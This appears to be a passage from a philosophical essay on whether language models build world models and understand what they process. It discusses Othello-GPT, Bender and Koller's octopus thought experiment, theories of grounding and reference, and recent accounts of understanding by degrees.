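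The other differences remain. A player who has worked out what a switch does can rely on it for the rest of the game and knows that the game contains everything needed to win, but someone reading about Janet and Penny has neither guarantee.

One mistake in general game playing came from a game called Farmers. Its written rules don't say that a player who buys or grows one commodity loses the different one held before, though common sense would supply both rules. The models applied the missing rules anyway, and the researchers scored the resulting states as wrong. This is an error in a closed domain, where nothing happens unless the rules say so. But in a story or an office, a competent reader usually fills in what the writer forgot to mention. A model therefore has to distinguish the two kinds of situation, and scores on games alone can't measure whether it does.

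Tests outside games often give the model much of the state. Matsutani and colleagues also used Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites, such as finding a basketball league's leader in assists. Models chose the right action more often when the prompt included solved examples from other sites. At every step, though, the prompt also contained the code of the current page, the correct actions so far and a short list of page elements to choose from. The model therefore had to understand an unfamiliar page but did not have to keep track of a changing situation.

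Running a shop is more open-ended. In 2025, Anthropic had its language model Claude run a small one, and Marcus uses the result as evidence that Claude had no model of the business. An employee pointed out that a discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

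Claude may have had no usable picture of who its customers were, or it may have had one and given in to the next customer who asked for a discount. It may also have lost its earlier decision about discounts because that decision was no longer in the text it could read. Anthropic could test these explanations by asking Claude, just before each sale, how many of its customers are staff and what the discount will cost. If the answers are wrong, Claude lacks the facts it needs. If they are right and it still gives the discount, it has the facts but isn't acting on them, much as Gemma 3 formed a map of the grid but could hardly use it.

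## Would a world model amount to understanding?

Suppose that a model represents its domain accurately and uses the representation. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of the online teaching company Coursera, would say that it understands the domain to some extent. Ng (2023), in *Does AI Understand the World?*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. Othello-GPT built a world model from nothing but lists of moves.
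2. Language models trained on human text build world models too.
3. A system with a sufficiently complex model of the world understands the world to some extent.

He concludes that large language models understand the world to some extent. He adds that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding, so this is a question for philosophy.

The Othello experiments support the claim that the network has a record of the board and uses it. The evidence is thinner for Ng's further claim that the network discovered the rules. Extending the conclusion from Othello to human text needs much more support. Ng says he has "little doubt" about it, and his main example is that a model fine-tuned to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages. This suggests that the model represents requests similarly across languages. But a model could learn to do this from how the languages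 are used, for example in translated texts, without tracking the things the requests are about.

No experiment on a network can establish a link between world models and understanding without some account of what understanding is.

### Meaning from form alone

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only to predict text can't learn what the text means. They define meaning as a relation

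M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I the set of things people intend to communicate with them. M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use expression e to convey intent i. To understand e is to recover i from it. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a window, which isn't part of the language, so Bender and Koller think that nobody could learn M from expressions alone.

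They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies from patterns in the messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it repeats something B used to say in similar conversations, such as "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here because it can't connect the words to objects. They gave GPT-2 the same problem, and it replied, "You're not going to get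 away with this!"

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that later models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, so they consider an octopus whose deception might never be discovered. This version is harder to test, but it is also harder to dismiss because it suggests that even perfect replies could be meaningless to the octopus.

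Training a model to predict tokens doesn't rule out understanding, because the training objective doesn't fully describe what the model learned to do. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the mistake of assuming otherwise the "redescription fallacy". Bender and Koller make a better argument against understanding, claiming that the necessary information is missing from the training data, however much of it there is. They limit this argument to systems that learn only from text prediction, which excludes most current chatbots, whose training also includes human ratings and often images.

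### Othello and coconuts

The argument applies to Othello-GPT, which was trained only on lists of moves. Whether the model understands those lists depends on what they mean. Bender and Koller accept that people can communicate about abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and file systems, and they define the meaning of a Java program as the function that turns its inputs into its outputs. By analogy, the meaning of a list of Othello moves could be the position it leads to. Understanding the list would then mean working out the position from the moves, and the probes and edits described earlier show that Othello-GPT does this.

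Bender and Koller's discussion of Java suggests how form could be enough here. They imagine a model that learns from all the Java code published on GitHub but never sees a program's inputs or outputs. If asked to run a program, it would have no way to determine what the code does. They concede that real code includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. They say a learner could use these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

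Every move in an Othello transcript is a little like a unit test, because it shows that the previous position allowed that move. Othello-GPT learned to treat moves this way from next-token training alone. So if a move's role in the game is its meaning, the claim that form can never yield meaning is too strong.

There is good reason to think that a square is nothing more than its role in the game. If you turn the board through 180 degrees, the starting position looks the same, but the square that was D3 is now where E6 used to be. Renaming every square to match would turn a large collection of random games into one with the same statistics, so the network can't learn from transcripts which physical corner is A1. The rules don't depend on this, and a player who had the board the wrong way round throughout would play just as well.

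"Coconut" is different, because a model could learn a great deal about the word's role from text and still be unable to pick out a coconut from a pile of fruit. It could learn that coconuts grow on palms, contain a sweet liquid and hurt when they land on someone, and it might give good advice about catapults. Bender and Koller make a similar point with a model that learns from English text and, separately, from photographs without captions. It could not tell how many dogs in a picture are jumping, because nothing has connected the word "dog" with the animals in the photographs.

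The Othello result therefore counts against Bender and Koller's general principle but does little to answer their example. If ordinary text records some of the consequences of what it describes, as Othello transcripts do, how much a model can learn from it is partly an empirical question.

### Can a text-trained model refer to things?

Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think a model needs to see a coconut for its internal states to be about coconuts. They begin by separating five things that researchers have called "grounding":

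- *referential* grounding connects a representation to something in the world, as "Paris" is connected to the city;
- *sensorimotor* grounding connects it to perception and movement, as "football" might be connected to the feel of a kick;
- *relational* grounding connects it to other words, as "bachelor" is connected to "unmarried";
- *communicative* grounding is the process by which two speakers make sure they have understood each other;
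- *epistemic* grounding connects it to a store of information, such as a medical database.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that referential grounding is the kind of grounding that matters for whether a system's states have meaning of their own. The psychologist Stevan Harnad illustrated the difficulty in 1990 by imagining someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each word leads only to more words. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that pictures don't automatically solve this. Linking the word "coconut" to an image of one connects two representations inside the system, but doesn't explain how the image came to be about coconuts. They conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference.

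Their own answer relies on causal history. Coconuts affected the people who wrote about them, their texts affected the model's weights, and the weights affect what the model writes. A causal chain isn't enough, because it doesn't explain how the model's state could be wrong about coconuts. Many philosophers add that a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and training can give a state a function.

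This may be why Coelho Mollo and Millière think the case is strongest for models trained on human feedback. In next-token training, a model that predicts "Coconuts sink in water" gets credit if that is what the writer wrote. A human rater may mark the same sentence down because coconuts float. Training on human feedback therefore makes the model's success depend on how coconuts behave as well as on what people write about them.

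According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière also accept that models can achieve reference in limited domains without human feedback. Othello-GPT might qualify, although most of what is known about it comes from the version trained on computer-generated games, whose causal chain leads back to a simulated board rather than a physical one.

This account is compatible with much of Bender and Koller's octopus story. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. The octopus could likewise have states that refer to coconuts without being able to recognise one.

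*Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly leave open whether language models understand anything. Reference would answer the objection that a model's states are about nothing, but it would show little beyond that, since a paper map of Paris refers to Paris without understanding anything.

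### Understanding by degrees

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a definition that could apply to a map's user, whether that user is a person or a machine. A system S understands a property p of a target T to the extent that:

- S contains a model M that is adequate for predicting p;
- M tracks p without memorising it;
- stable "bridge principles" connect the parts of M with the parts of T;
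- S can use M to derive p, at least approximately.

To separate tracking from memorising, Freeborn uses the length of a description. If D is the data and H a hypothesis about it, then H compresses the data when

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis, L(D | H) is what remains to be said about the data once we have it, and L(D) is the length of the full list. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a list of results takes 1,000 bits. A rule that takes 50 bits to state, with exceptions that take another 30, reduces this to 80. A lookup table saves nothing.

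Compression isn't enough, because a shortcut such as using the rulers in the skin-lesion photographs also compresses the training data. Freeborn therefore adds that predictions should stay the same under changes that don't affect p. In Othello, one such change is to reach the same board by a different order of moves. Vafa and colleagues made this change in their consistency tests. By Freeborn's standard, their results mean that the network trained on random games understands Othello far better than the one trained on championship games, although both have the same architecture.

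Freeborn considers all four conditions met in Othello-GPT and concludes that it understands the game and the state of the board. The conclusion about the board is well supported. Understanding the game involves more than understanding the board, and it is still unclear whether the network has a general rule for how discs turn over.

The definition allows for this because understanding comes in degrees. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could use his records to predict where Mars would be, Kepler could derive its positions from an ellipse, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a force. In Freeborn's view, each understood more than the last. By the same reasoning, a network that represents only Kepler's ellipses has some understanding of orbits, but less than it would if it also represented force.

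Freeborn thinks that neural networks typically have "fractured understanding", a patchwork of real regularities that don't form a unified whole. Evidence for one part of a patchwork doesn't support the other parts, as it would in a unified theory. For example, if one neuron's rule for discs placed on A4 proves reliable, that is no evidence that a separate rule for H4 is reliable. Patchworks are common because many are possible, training can find them by small improvements, and there is little pressure to replace them once they predict well.

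Networks can learn to do more than answer the examples they were trained on. Freeborn trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 60% of the possible pairs. It soon answered those pairs correctly but did badly on the rest for a long time, until its accuracy on them rose sharply to nearly 100%. Its scores for each answer then showed the regular pattern expected if they depended on the sum. The training penalised large weights, which favours simpler solutions.

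The definition's main weakness is that the verdict can depend on what counts as part of the system. In another example, a network learns a formula that describes the surface of a ring doughnut, and a separate program extracts the surface and works out how many holes it has. Freeborn credits the system with understanding that there is one hole. The main text includes the extraction program in the system, but a footnote describes it as the investigator's tool. If the footnote is right, the system never derives the number of holes, so it fails the fourth condition.

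Othello has a milder version of this problem. The bridge principles include the convention that each token stands for a particular square, and the network can't fully recover that convention from the transcripts. The condition holds only if the system includes the software that turns squares into tokens. This link is easy to supply for Othello, but it is much less clear what the corresponding link would be for "coconut", which restates Bender and Koller's complaint.

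Freeborn doesn't extend the conclusion about Othello to language models. Researchers would first have to show that a model understands language, and then that this lets it understand the world. Ng doesn't distinguish between these two steps.

### Using a map and making one

In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) grants that a system has a meaningful representation and reasons with it successfully, and asks what else we can conclude about its abilities.

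Suppose two systems have the same map of six places in a town, showing which of the 15 possible pairs are connected by a passage. Both use the same search procedure, so both can find the shortest route between any two places, including routes nobody has asked about before. Each then receives reports about six places in another town, covering all 15 pairs. One system draws a new map, while the other ignores the reports and keeps its old one. Questions about the first town could not have revealed this difference, because both systems answer them identically.

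Wu also distinguishes between learning from a description and learning from examples. A system might apply any stated rule without error, such as "a device counts if it has a trigger and a charge", but still be unable to work out the rule from a set of labelled devices, even when only one of the rules under consideration fits them.

These distinctions lead to five kinds of achievement, none of which automatically brings the others with it. The table applies them to Othello-GPT:

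| Achievement | What it would involve in Othello | Evidence from Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the same thing in different forms | Treating different move orders that reach the same board alike | Strong for the network trained on random games |
| Applying a structure already acquired | Predicting legal moves from the board, including on boards it has never met | Strong |
| Acquiring a structure from a description | Reading the rules of a new game and following them | None |
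| Acquiring a structure from examples | Working out a new game from transcripts, with its weights fixed | None |
| Keeping what it acquires | Still knowing the new game in a later session | None |

Wu credits the network with applying a board representation that it acquired in training. Othello-GPT's training procedure learned the game from examples by adjusting the network's weights millions of times. The finished network has been shown only to use the result, not to learn a game from examples on its own.

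Wu's proof that a system can have one of these abilities without the other is simple, because Wu is free to define a system that ignores new reports. The proof doesn't show that any real network is like this. Wu accepts that other evidence could justify crediting a model with the ability to learn, and acknowledges that Ng never claimed Othello-GPT could discover new games. The framework is more useful for sorting evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro simulated games from a written description of their rules. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to learn from what happens and choose informative actions, so success in one task doesn't establish success in the other.

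Freeborn and Wu thus draw different but compatible conclusions from the same Othello result. Freeborn concludes that the network understands Othello to some degree. Wu can accept this if "understands" means that the network represents the board and predicts moves from it. Wu would object only if someone inferred from this that the network could come to understand chess.

The two papers also measure different things. One network might learn a single general rule for flipping discs but be unable to learn any other game. Another might play Othello clumsily but be able to pick up a new game from a page of instructions. The first has more of what Freeborn calls understanding of Othello, while the second has a capacity that matters more in unfamiliar situations. Neither framework gives a reason to rank one network above the other overall, and asking which one "really understands" would hide the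 difference between their abilities.

### Disagreements about evidence and about the word

Millière and Buckner observe that researchers use words such as "understanding" in different ways, and that their background assumptions often determine what they accept as evidence. If two researchers knew exactly what a model would do in every situation and how it would do it, and still disagreed about whether it understands, more experiments would not settle the disagreement.

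Some of the disagreements would disappear. Whether Othello-GPT has a general rule for flipping discs is an empirical question, and so is whether models trained on human text build world models, as Ng claims. Experiments could also address part of the dispute about "coconut". Researchers could connect a model trained only on text to a camera and count how many labelled pictures it needs before it can name objects for which it has no labelled pictures. If it needs far fewer than a similar model not trained on text, then text had already supplied much of what it takes to recognise a coconut.

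Mitchell and Freeborn could agree on every fact about Othello-GPT's neurons and still describe it differently, because Mitchell wants a world model to be compact and adaptable, while Freeborn counts a patchwork as partial understanding. Wu discusses work by Gupta and Pruthi, who question whether tracking states and the changes between them captures the insight that explains *why* something is so. Whether understanding requires such insight depends on how one defines the word, but the definition doesn't affect whether a given model has the insight.

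No experiment on a language model can settle the dispute about reference, which is over whether a causal history is enough for the model's states to be about coconuts. But the dispute isn't just about the choice of words, because a theory of reference also has to give sensible answers about people, including people who can't tell an elm from a beech.

The choice of word still affects what people expect of a system. Someone who hears that a system "understands contracts" will probably expect it to handle a clause unlike any it has processed before. Good results on familiar contracts would justify the word in Freeborn's sense, but not that expectation.
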